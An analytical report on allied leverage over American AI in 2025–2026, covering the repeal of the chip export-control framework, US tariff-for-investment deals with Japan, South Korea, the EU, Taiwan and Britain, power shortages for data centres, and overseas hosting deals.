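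In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement at a senator's request. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the framework was still legally in effect because BIS had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the framework, since the government has five years to bring a case. For a year and a half, then, Poland's cap remained law but was not enforced, and Poland depended on an instruction to American enforcement staff that BIS could have reversed.

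BIS repealed most of the framework on 19 November 2026. It removed the category for model weights but kept the worldwide reach of its rule on advanced chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan can therefore remain subject to American rules wherever it is shipped.

The repeal did not change the underlying legal authority, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the President regulate technology exports and lets the Commerce Department list controlled items and require licences for them. The framework was only one use of these powers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the department used export controls in June 2026 against two models that were already in service.

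### Why Washington withdrew the framework

The official explanation supports the view that allied objections mattered. BIS said the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which was also the allies' complaint. But an administration discarding its predecessor's rule has good reason to list every complaint against it. BIS's first complaint was that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, noted that BIS's reasons closely matched the industry's criticisms. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from both industry and allies, without saying which had more effect.

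Industry critics feared, among other things, that if American companies could not sell freely, foreign rivals would take their customers and eventually catch up, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* recounts. This argument gave middle-group countries some leverage they had not gained by bargaining, because it treated losing their business as harmful to the US.

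The timing suggests a commercial motive, tied more to buyers in the Gulf than in Europe. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and agreements on AI chips and data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group, followed that week. Reuters reported a preliminary deal under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least ten times what the cap would have allowed over three years. The new administration was also undoing other Biden policies on AI, and might have dropped this one even without foreign complaints.

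No public document shows that an ally's objection changed the decision. Most likely, a new administration hostile to Biden's AI policy agreed with American companies that wanted to sell more chips, and allied complaints gave both a useful argument. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of allied leverage. Poland benefited because Nvidia and Microsoft wanted its business. It could expect less help from them once chips became so scarce that the companies could sell them all elsewhere.

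The evidence better supports the view that allies now needed US permission, at least as a description of the law. Washington ranked its allies without their agreement, and after the withdrawal it could do so again. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggested that new restrictions might give the US leverage in trade negotiations, and Leicht warned countries not to be "too sure of their odds in the next round". But this legal power over chips does not show that allied leverage had fallen since 2023. Washington had earlier asked the Dutch and Japanese for help with machines that they made, and the Dutch still had their machines in 2025, when Washington was rationing chips that American companies designed.

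The 17 EU members have so far fared better in the next round of rules. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed the framework, imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would reach China. No EU member is on that list. The Commerce Secretary can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

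## Tariffs and investment pledges, 2025 to 2026

While BIS was deciding what should replace the Diffusion Framework, the White House was negotiating with the same allies over tariffs. Between May 2025 and February 2026 it reached deals with Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which is not a treaty ally but makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. All except Britain promised very large investments in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The terms are lopsided, but most of the bargaining was not about AI, so they don't show that allies had lost their leverage over it.

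| | Japan | South Korea | EU | Taiwan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tariff threatened or in force | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Tariff agreed | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10%, with relief for cars |
| Pledge | $550bn | $350bn, including $150bn for shipbuilding | $600bn from companies | $250bn from companies, plus $250bn in credit guarantees | None |
| Share of 2024 GDP | 14% | 19% | 3% | 31%, without the guarantees | None |
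| Who chooses projects | US President | US President, for $200bn | Companies | Companies | Not applicable |
| Profits | Half each up to a set amount, then 90% to the US | The same on $200bn; Korean companies keep shipbuilding profits | No split | No split | Not applicable |
| Penalty for not paying | Smaller payouts, higher tariffs | Higher tariffs possible | None stated | None stated | Not applicable |

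The shares are based on GDP of about $4.02 trillion for Japan, $1.87 trillion for South Korea, $19.4 trillion for the EU and $0.8 trillion for Taiwan. The shares are only a rough guide to the burden, because state-backed lenders support Japan's pledge and most of South Korea's, whereas European and Taiwanese companies would invest their own money and keep the returns.

### Japan's profit split

The US-Japan *Memorandum of Understanding* of 4 September 2025 gave the American side most of the control. A committee chaired by the US Commerce Secretary recommends projects, and the President selects from them. Before recommending a project, the committee should consult a joint body that includes Japanese officials, but it need not follow their advice. Once the President selects a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to supply the dollars. The President can select projects until 19 January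 2029, the day before his term ends.

Japan may refuse to fund a project, but it then loses part of its income from the investments, and the President may set a new tariff at whatever rate he chooses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan broke the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025). As long as Japan pays, the US "does not intend" to raise the agreed tariffs. The US should also prefer Japanese suppliers to other foreign ones where feasible, and it intends to help projects with land, water, power and permits. None of this is legally binding, and either government can end the arrangement by written notice.

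The profit split is harsher than "half each" suggests, as a sample project with invented figures shows. Suppose that Japan puts $10 billion into a power plant with an expected life of 20 years, and that the agreed interest rate is 5 per cent. In the first year Japan is due a twentieth of its money back plus interest:

$10bn ÷ 20 + 5% × $10bn = $0.5bn + $0.5bn = $1bn

The two governments share the plant's free cash equally until each has received that $1 billion. The US then receives 90 per cent of any further cash and Japan 10 per cent.

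| Free cash in the first year | Shared equally | Shared 90/10 | US receives | Japan receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2bn | $1.2bn | None | $0.6bn | $0.6bn |
| $2bn | $2bn | None | $1bn | $1bn |
| $3bn | $2bn | $1bn | $1.9bn | $1.1bn |

The plant therefore has to earn twice what Japan is owed for the year before Japan is repaid in full for that year. Unpaid amounts carry over to later years. If the plant earns $2 billion every year, an excellent return, Japan receives $16.2 billion over the 20 years and the US, whose government has put in no capital, receives $23.8 billion. If it earns $1.2 billion a year, each side receives $12 billion. Japan's return is then about 1.8 per cent a year, before any US taxes, on money lent at 5 per cent.

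The penalty removes interest from the amount Japan is due. If the plant earned $2 billion in its first year, Japan's income would drop from $1 billion to $0.6 billion. The reduced payouts would last until the US had collected extra income equal to the sum Japan had failed to provide.

Japan softened the terms during the negotiations. Chou, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, notes that the initial agreement gave the US 90 per cent of the profits, with no provision for Japan to recover its money first. An essay on trade law, *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025), recounts how Japan's negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, established that Japan would provide loans and guarantees. American officials had made the pledge sound more like a cash payment.

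### What the other allies negotiated

South Korea agreed to the outline of its deal in July 2025 but did not sign until 14 November. The full $350 billion would have used up most of its foreign currency reserves of about $420 billion, and the government feared the won would fall. The delay improved the terms. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) caps the amount South Korea must provide at $20 billion a year, about 1 per cent of its GDP.

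The US President still selects the projects, but only from those the American committee judges in good faith to be "commercially reasonable", meaning likely to repay the investment. The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025) also quotes the Korean industry minister's assurance that Korean companies will keep all the profits from the $150 billion for shipbuilding. The commercial test may be a smaller gain for South Korea than it looks. Osterberg's *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU* points out that South Korea's own implementing law gives projects that fail the test another route to approval.

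In the same fact sheet, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and reaffirmed its commitment to defend the country, and South Korea promised to buy more American weapons. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the $350 billion was a payment for lower tariffs and how much was for military protection.

The EU conceded less on investment. President Trump had threatened it with a 30 per cent tariff, according to CBS News, and the EU had prepared retaliatory tariffs on about €93 billion of American goods. The *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) says only that European companies "are expected to invest" $600 billion by 2028. The German Marshall Fund observed that this wording, which replaced a looser version from July, made clear that the EU itself would not be investing. The European Commission cannot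 order companies to invest in the United States. The EU did promise to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, buy $750 billion of American energy and loosen some environmental and corporate rules. The statement does not mention the EU's AI Act.

Taiwan signed an investment memorandum with the US in January 2026 and a trade agreement the following month. The general US tariff on Taiwanese goods fell from 20 to 15 per cent, Focus Taiwan reported. Taiwan also plans to buy nearly $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment by 2029, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Taiwan's vice premier said the memorandum set no timeline for the $250 billion of investment, according to OCAC News.

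### Chips, power and technology agreements

The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. This was a small concession, because the EU was already planning gigafactories and no European company could supply the chips. The EU also plans to adopt security rules in line with American ones, to keep technology away from "destinations of concern". Once those rules are in place, the US "will endeavor to facilitate" chip exports, which commits it only to try, and only on chips. However, the pledge treats the EU as a single buyer, which the Diffusion Framework had not.

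Taiwan's deal has the most direct bearing on the AI supply chain. Its companies promised to build chip, energy and AI production capacity in the United States, and Washington tied their tariff relief to how much they build. In January 2026 the US put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, exempted those going to American data centres, and kept open the possibility of wider duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the Taiwanese memorandum sets quotas for imports free of such duties:

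- While a company is building an American factory, it may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying.
- After the factory opens, it may import 1.5 times the new capacity.

A Taiwanese company building an American factory with capacity for 100,000 silicon wafers a year could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year duty-free during construction, and 150,000 a year once the factory was finished. It could then still supply 60 per cent of its American sales from Taiwan without paying the tariff. The quotas encourage companies to move production, but they also show how badly American AI companies need Taiwanese chips in the meantime. A heavy tariff with no exemption would have raised costs for Nvidia and its customers first.

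Other allies negotiated protection from the same tariff. The US capped its tariff on EU chips at 15 per cent and promised South Korea terms no worse than those it gives any country with a comparable chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. So South Korea, which makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI systems, gained from Taiwan's bargaining as well as its own.

The Japanese and Korean funds have so far gone mostly to electricity projects. South Korea's first project is a $22.3 billion, 6,472-megawatt gas plant in Encinal, Texas, which should start operating in 2029 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Fact Sheet*, 30 September 2026). Lee (2026), in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*, reports that the plant will supply data centres, though the contract to sell its power may not be final until 2027. South Korea and the United States also announced a framework for eight nuclear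 reactors and a review of a gas project in Alaska.

Osterberg explains that chip factories are a poor fit for these funds. A power plant can have one owner and another operator, but a chipmaker wants to own the factory where it uses its most sensitive technology. Chipmakers can also raise money cheaply elsewhere during an AI boom, so they have little need for a government fund that demands American ownership.

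In October 2026 Japan agreed to help finance one chip project, a GlobalFoundries factory in New York State that will cost about $10 billion and may have a second factory beside it. According to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026), Tokyo Electron will supply equipment, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo will supply materials and Renesas will buy some of the chips. The new factory will depend on Japanese machines. GlobalFoundries does not make the most advanced AI processors, so the project adds to American chip production without replacing Taiwan's.

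Britain signed a separate technology agreement with the US in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea followed in October. All three cover joint research, common approaches to AI policy and cooperation between the countries' AI testing institutes. They also commit the governments to promote exports of American AI, which benefits American sellers as much as allied buyers.

None of these deals guarantees allies access to frontier models, obliges American companies to sell them abroad, or limits Washington's power to impose export controls on them. There is no public sign that allies asked for such terms. In 2025 their companies could subscribe to the best American models on much the same terms as American companies, so allies seem to have missed an opportunity rather than been refused. The omission hurt allies in June 2026, when Washington restricted two Anthropic models and they had no agreement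 to invoke.

### Britain's suspended technology deal

Unusually, Britain pledged no money to the United States in its agreement. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). The agreement was an informal memorandum that would take effect only as the two countries made progress on their wider trade deal of May 2025.

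Washington used that condition to suspend the agreement in December 2025. American negotiators were unhappy with British food standards, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on the revenue of large technology companies that falls mainly on American ones. Talks resumed in February 2026. By late October the deal had only partly revived, according to Kirkwood, and the two sides had not settled the tax or the online safety rules. The US had meanwhile threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

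Here Washington held up cooperation on AI to win concessions on something else. Britain had little to bargain with, since it wanted the research partnership more than the US did. But its immediate loss was modest, because the memorandum was not binding and the companies could build their data centres without it. Britain had also kept the tax despite the threat, more than a year after the agreement was signed. A government that had no leverage, or was unwilling to accept any loss, would probably have dropped it by then.

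### How much money has moved

Japan has announced projects worth far more than it has lent. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に*, reports finance ministry figures for the end of September 2026:

| | Amount | Share of the $550bn pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Seven announced projects, estimated total cost | About $130bn | 24% |
| Loans approved, from all lenders | About $11bn | 2% |
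| Of which from Japan's state-owned lender, JBIC | About $3.7bn | 0.7% |

Three gas plants account for 96 per cent of the approved loans. The American banks Citibank and JPMorgan Chase joined JBIC in lending $4.61 billion for the plants in Pennsylvania and Texas because the projects need more dollars than Japanese lenders can easily supply, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026).

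The finance ministry said in October that lending had not gone as expected, and questioned whether JBIC needed the roughly ¥10 trillion it had budgeted for American projects in the next financial year. JBIC may lend only where repayment is reasonably certain, and the memorandum respects each country's laws, so Japan has a legal reason to turn down projects that don't meet that condition. IFR's *Lenders cast wary eye over Trump-driven Japan-US financings* (2026) had already reported in April that commercial banks were cautious.

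South Korea has paid $2.4 billion, or 0.7 per cent of its pledge, all of it for the Texas plant. *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* (Nam, 2026) reported that disputes over cost overruns and ownership had stalled the project as recently as early September. Osterberg thinks the slow start shows commitment, since South Korea spent the time setting up a dedicated investment corporation with its own funding. Osterberg's employer, the Korea Economic Institute, distributes its work on behalf of a South Korean state institute. The slow start also suits the South Korean government because it is worried about its currency.

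The European and Taiwanese pledges are harder to track, because nobody has published a baseline for measuring "additional" investment. Lutnick said Taiwan's $250 billion included $100 billion that the chipmaker TSMC had announced in March 2025. Without that sum, the new money is about 19 per cent of Taiwan's GDP, not 31. European companies were already investing heavily in America, and some of the $600 billion would surely have gone there without a deal.

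### After the Supreme Court ruling

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the country-wide tariffs did not authorise tariffs. If allies had promised investment only to escape those tariffs, they now had a reason to reopen the terms.

Allies mostly kept their pledges after the court struck down the tariffs. The European Parliament's trade committee postponed a vote on the EU's side of the bargain, but the deal survived. In September, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) still described the EU as committed to buying American chips. A month after the ruling, Japan announced a second group of projects worth up to $73 billion. It later announced the New York chip project, worth up to $21 billion with the second factory. By value, more than 70 per cent of Japan's announced projects came after the ruling. South Korea announced its first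 project seven months after the ruling. Neither Japan nor South Korea is publicly known to have asked for a smaller total.

This shows that the pledges did not depend on one American law, but not that they would survive without tariff pressure, because that pressure continued. The ruling left in place the tariffs on cars, steel and other goods imposed under a separate national security law, and car tariffs matter greatly to Japan and South Korea. The administration also found replacements for the tariffs it lost. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that it has put a 12.5 per cent tariff on many South Korean goods over imports made with forced labour, under a law against unfair trade practices. A second investigation, into industrial overcapacity, covers 16 economies. If it led to an additional tariff of more than 2.5 percentage points, South Korea would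 pay more than the 15 per cent it negotiated.

South Korea gained little security by paying. Days after Seoul made its first payment, President Trump threatened to double tariffs on South Korea unless it joined the $54 billion gas project in Alaska. This is close to the pattern of one-way concessions that would suggest declining leverage, because the ally has paid while the United States can easily break its promise, or at least threaten to.

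### Do poor terms mean weak AI leverage?

The allies with the most to offer the AI industry made the largest pledges for their size. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea makes the memory and Japan makes many of the tools and materials. Britain has few such inputs and pledged nothing. If leverage over AI had determined the terms, the allies with more of it should have made smaller pledges for their size.

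Trade explains much of this order. The President aimed the tariffs at countries that sell more to the US than they buy from it, and by American figures the US has a surplus in goods with Britain. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have large surpluses with the US and rely on it for protection against China or North Korea. The EU also has a large surplus, and many of its members need American help against Russia, but it has a huge market and had a list of retaliatory tariffs ready. Its pledge was the vaguest of the four.

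In the early deal of the bargaining example, a tariff threat that cut the ally's fallback from 30 to 20 would lower its payoff from 45 to 40, even if its AI assets stayed the same. A poor trade deal is therefore consistent with AI leverage that is rising, falling or unused. No ally is known to have threatened to withhold AI inputs during these talks.

Owning a chokepoint may even have led Washington to demand more. It wanted chip production to move to America, so it asked the most of the places that had it. Moving that production is the part of the deals most likely to weaken allies later. Each advanced factory that TSMC opens in Arizona gives the United States a better alternative to chips made in Taiwan, and would continue to do so long after the tariffs ended. Taiwan's concession could therefore do more lasting damage to its bargaining position than Japan's much larger one, which pays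 mainly for power plants.

Power plants help American AI companies too, by relieving a power shortage that might otherwise push them to build data centres abroad. An ally that finances electricity in Texas therefore makes its own offer to host data centres less attractive, though the sums paid so far are too small for this to matter much.

The investments might also give allies some influence, though more likely as suppliers than as owners. The American government or its nominee manages each of the companies that hold Japan's investments, and Japan could not move a gas plant out of the United States. But if Tokyo Electron equips the New York factory, GlobalFoundries will need Tokyo Electron's parts and engineers for years. The Commerce Department also says it intends to let Korean companies supply turbines to other American projects.

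The money that allies have not yet paid is a more immediate source of leverage. Japan still has about 98 per cent of its pledge to lend, and South Korea still has more than 99 per cent of its pledge to pay. Both can delay the money, question a project's finances or ask for better terms. South Korea did this over the Texas plant, and its yearly cap on payments means most of its pledge will still be unpaid when the next American president takes office in January 2029. Neither government has yet asked for guaranteed access to models in return for the next instalment.

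## Electricity and sites for data centres, 2025 to 2026

Japan and South Korea are financing gas plants in the United States partly because American AI companies need more electricity than the grid can supply. This shortage is also the basis for the main argument against an early peak in allied leverage. If American companies run short of power and building sites at home, they will have to go abroad. Countries that can provide land, electricity, permits and grid connections for data centres that run or train AI will then be able to trade hosting for access to models. The shortage is real, but most allies take longer than the United States to get a data centre running, and the hosting deals so far contain few promises about models.

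### What a large data centre needs

Most of the money goes on chips and servers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the upfront cost. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour do little to attract a company. Switching the chips on sooner matters far more. The study models a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, and estimates how much value various setbacks would destroy:

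| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| State tax breaks end | $338m |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172m |
| Hot climate, so more cooling | $60m |

The exact figures depend on many contestable assumptions, as acknowledged in the study, but they explain why companies will pay a lot for an early start.

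Connecting to the grid often takes longest. A large site may need new transmission lines and transformers, and the grid operator first has to check that it can supply the site without putting other customers' supply at risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list waits of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain and more than five around Tokyo.

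Some companies avoid the queue by burning gas in turbines on site, which can save a year or more. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, and it becomes hard to manage at a gigawatt, the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

Permits and public opposition cause further delays, in America and elsewhere. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Google had been told to stop work on data centres in Finland after clearing an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was finished.

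The Carnegie study estimates that, taking grid connections and on-site power together, a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If American projects slowed by a year, the United States would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Some allies could then offer a real advantage in speed, but Britain, Germany and South Korea would still have to speed up.

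### Is America running out of power?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres worldwide to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. They used 485 in 2025, by the agency's own figures in IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Spread evenly over the year, the 2030 figure is a constant draw of about 114 gigawatts:

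1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.114 TW = 114 GW

The same outlook, published in November 2026, warns that the grid may not keep up. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about equal to Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market's current peak demand. Asianet Newsable's account of the outlook names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support. Denmark and Finland are allied countries, so a company that leaves a queue in Virginia may have to wait in Denmark too.

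Despite the shortage, the largest sites are still in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to each site's computing equipment. In early November the top three were Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses (1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 in Memphis (946), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). An apparent later update by Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. The five largest sites under construction are also in the United States, including Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

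American companies are therefore still finding power for very large projects, though perhaps later or at a higher price than they would like. Epoch counts a planned site only once construction has started, so its ranking would not yet reflect a company's decision last month to give up on Virginia and look in Canada.

### How much capacity lies outside the United States

Estimates differ because nobody has a full list of the world's AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had almost three-quarters of advanced computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14 per cent, which leaves about 11 per cent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that leaves only 2 per cent for the rest of the world in 2026, but its own estimate for Europe alone is about 5 per cent. A reasonable guess for all countries other than the US and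 China is 5 to 10 per cent.

Much less of that is suitable for training frontier models. Epoch's five largest operating sites are all in the United States. Epoch's list covered only about 26 per cent of the world's AI computing power in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, but Epoch looks for the biggest sites first and thinks it has probably missed few of them. The allied share of sites on the scale of New Carlisle is therefore close to zero in late 2026.

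Some of the AI computing power in allied countries belongs to US companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Announced projects would change this only slowly. The Europe 2031 forecast expects 373 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2031. On its figures, the main hosts would have these shares:

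| Host | Capacity, in gigawatts | Share of the world in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Britain and Norway | 17.5 | 4.7% |
| UAE | 5 | 1.3% |
| South Korea | 4 | 1.1% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| Norway alone | 1.9 | 0.5% |

The rows for the UAE, South Korea and Canada include every announced gigawatt-scale project in full, but companies are unlikely to build them all. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and argue that even a single-digit share of world supply could do real harm if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. No ally is likely to have much more than 1 per cent by itself, so several governments would have to act together.

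### Three hosting deals

OpenAI has announced data centres abroad under the name Stargate, which it also uses for its American sites. The UAE is not a treaty ally, but it has the largest of these deals, so it is a good test of what a host can get. The table gives the terms that the parties announced or the press reported in 2025.

| | UAE | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 1 gigawatt, on a campus planned for 5 | 230 megawatts, perhaps 290 more later | Up to 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later |
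| Who owns the chips | G42, an Emirati company, has bought some; American companies own those in their own data centres | A joint venture of Nscale (British) and Aker (Norwegian) | Nscale |
| US licence needed for chips | Yes | Not under the rules enforced in 2025 | Not under the rules enforced in 2025 |
| Reserved for local use | About a fifth of imported chips go to G42 | No fixed share, but priority for local start-ups and researchers | No fixed share, but meant for British users |
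| Model access | ChatGPT nationwide | None announced | OpenAI models on British chips |

In the UAE, G42 builds the campus and American companies help to operate it, according to a Commerce Department statement quoted by Epoch AI. Washington controls the pace through chip licences. Its first approval for G42, in November 2025, covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Those chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 7 per cent of the planned gigawatt, if each drew about 2 kilowatts, as at the Abilene site. The one-fifth share reserved for G42 comes from the preliminary deal Reuters reported in May 2025.

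In return for these terms, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own and to bring its security rules closer to American ones, according to the White House. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions nationwide chatbot access in the UAE as one of the benefits OpenAI offers partner countries, but people in most countries can already buy that product. No published term gives the UAE access to models that OpenAI withholds from the public.

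Norway had cheap hydropower near Narvik, in the far north. The joint venture planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as the first customer. In Britain, OpenAI planned to rent Nscale's chips for work that British customers needed to keep under British law.

In April 2026, OpenAI paused the British project, citing energy costs and regulation, and Microsoft agreed to rent capacity near Narvik, Norway, that OpenAI had been expected to take. A host that wants models in return for power therefore needs a promise that also binds later tenants, because a promise that binds only OpenAI is worth little after OpenAI leaves. The British pause also suggests that high electricity prices can still stop a project, even if delays usually cost more.

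### Training and everyday use

A host's leverage over a company depends partly on what the company does at the site. Training a frontier model occupies a very large number of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Because users are not waiting for replies during training, the company can choose a site anywhere in the world before it builds. Once training has begun, the company can copy its saved progress to another site within hours or days. But training can resume there only if enough chips are free, and a replacement for a gigawatt site is hard to find.

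Everyday use means answering customers' requests, which a company can spread over many smaller sites. If it has spare chips, it can redirect requests elsewhere almost immediately. However, a distant site is a poor substitute for some customers, who need a fast response or must keep their data in the country. Hosting for everyday use is therefore easier for allies to attract and usually easier for a company to replace. Hosting for training would give an ally more leverage, but allies host very little training.

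The Carnegie model gives a rough idea of the cost of losing a site. A 100-megawatt data centre with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. If a company lost it and had no spare chips, replacing it in the United States would take about 24 months from approval:

24 × $200m = $4.8bn in lost revenue

The real loss would be smaller, because the company would save on running costs and might be able to ship the chips to another site. It would have to leave behind the building and the grid connection.

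A host country therefore has the most leverage after the company has built its data centre. Economists who studied oil and mining in the 1970s called this the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company gets good terms while it can still go elsewhere, but the terms worsen once it has invested. AI companies have better protection than miners did, because they replace chips every three to six years and can put the next generation in another country. They can also anticipate the problem, so a government known for reopening contracts would probably attract fewer of them.

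### The Europe 2031 proposal

Europe 2031 is a scenario in which Europe falls behind in AI, has its access to American models rationed, and loses most of its influence by 2031. To avoid this, Europe 2031 proposes bringing tens of gigawatts of AI data centres to Europe through special economic zones and much faster permits. It acknowledges that Europe cannot do this alone. American providers would take part, provided that the data centres stayed under European jurisdiction and Europe got guaranteed access to frontier AI.

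The case for acting now applies Leicht's argument about scarcity to regulation. Juijn, a co-author, told Science|Business that the EU's AI Act relies on American companies wanting to keep their European customers, which they may no longer care about once computing power is scarce. RAND similarly urged the European Commission to build infrastructure that would help it negotiate continued access to models.

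The target in the forecast behind the proposal is 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. That would be 56 gigawatts, 38 more than forecast under current plans. OpenAI's original Stargate plan priced 10 gigawatts at $500 billion, so the extra capacity might cost about $1.9 trillion. The Commission's plans are far smaller. It expects EU data centres of all kinds to grow from about 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2030, and estimates that expanding them will cost around €200 billion by 2036, according to The National's *Making our own choices EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026).

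Most of the extra capacity would also arrive late, in 2030 or 2031 by the paper's own account, even if Europe had made the decision in 2026. Until then, Europe would have little leverage, although contracts signed before construction could still include promises about access.

A more basic problem is that the forecast assumes AI chip factories are already at full capacity, so building in Europe would move chips from elsewhere without adding to the world's total. If chips are the main constraint, American companies don't need European sites to keep growing, and Europe's offer is worth much less to them. Sites that can supply power quickly are very valuable if power is the constraint, as Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has said it is at his company. The IEA reports shortages of both chips and power. The proposal's bargaining case depends on power remaining scarcer in America than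 in Europe, which is doubtful given Europe's long waits for grid connections.

### Competing hosts and a second buyer

A company choosing a site compares each country with the next best one, so a host can charge only for its advantage over that rival. In the Carnegie model, the UAE is worth 3.5 per cent more than the United States as a location, or about $350 million for a 100-megawatt site, which is roughly the most a company would give up to build there instead of at home. This small advantage may have disappeared after Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026. In the study's short-war scenario, the UAE is worth 1.7 per cent less than the United States.

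If delays to American data centres grew, Finland, Canada and India could all offer sites, and each offer would weaken the terms the others could get. Allies could avoid this by agreeing on a common demand, for instance that any company they host must sell them the same models it sells at home, but no group of hosts has done so.

Rivalry between Washington and Beijing could help hosts by giving them a second buyer. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica group in June and China's World AI Cooperation Organization three weeks later. Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and minerals that the AI industry needs. It has attracted Chinese investment and a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated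 Press that China's need for partners gives such "swing countries" power.

This is the best evidence that hosts can bargain successfully, but it applies poorly to allies. Britain or Norway could hardly invite a Chinese developer to build a frontier training site while relying on the United States for defence. Kazakhstan's position may not last either. The State Department said countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. Less than a month later, Indonesia, which the report also discusses, came under new American chip licensing rules.

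### American law in foreign data centres

An American operator remains subject to American law wherever its data centres are. TechCentral.ie cites the 2018 Cloud Act, which lets Washington demand data from American providers even when they store it abroad. Washington can also apply export controls to the chips and, as the June order showed, to the models. Jurisdiction over a building would give European courts some say, but the operator's parent company would still face orders from Washington. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* argues that Europe cannot realistically insulate itself from foreign law and ownership in the AI services it most needs.

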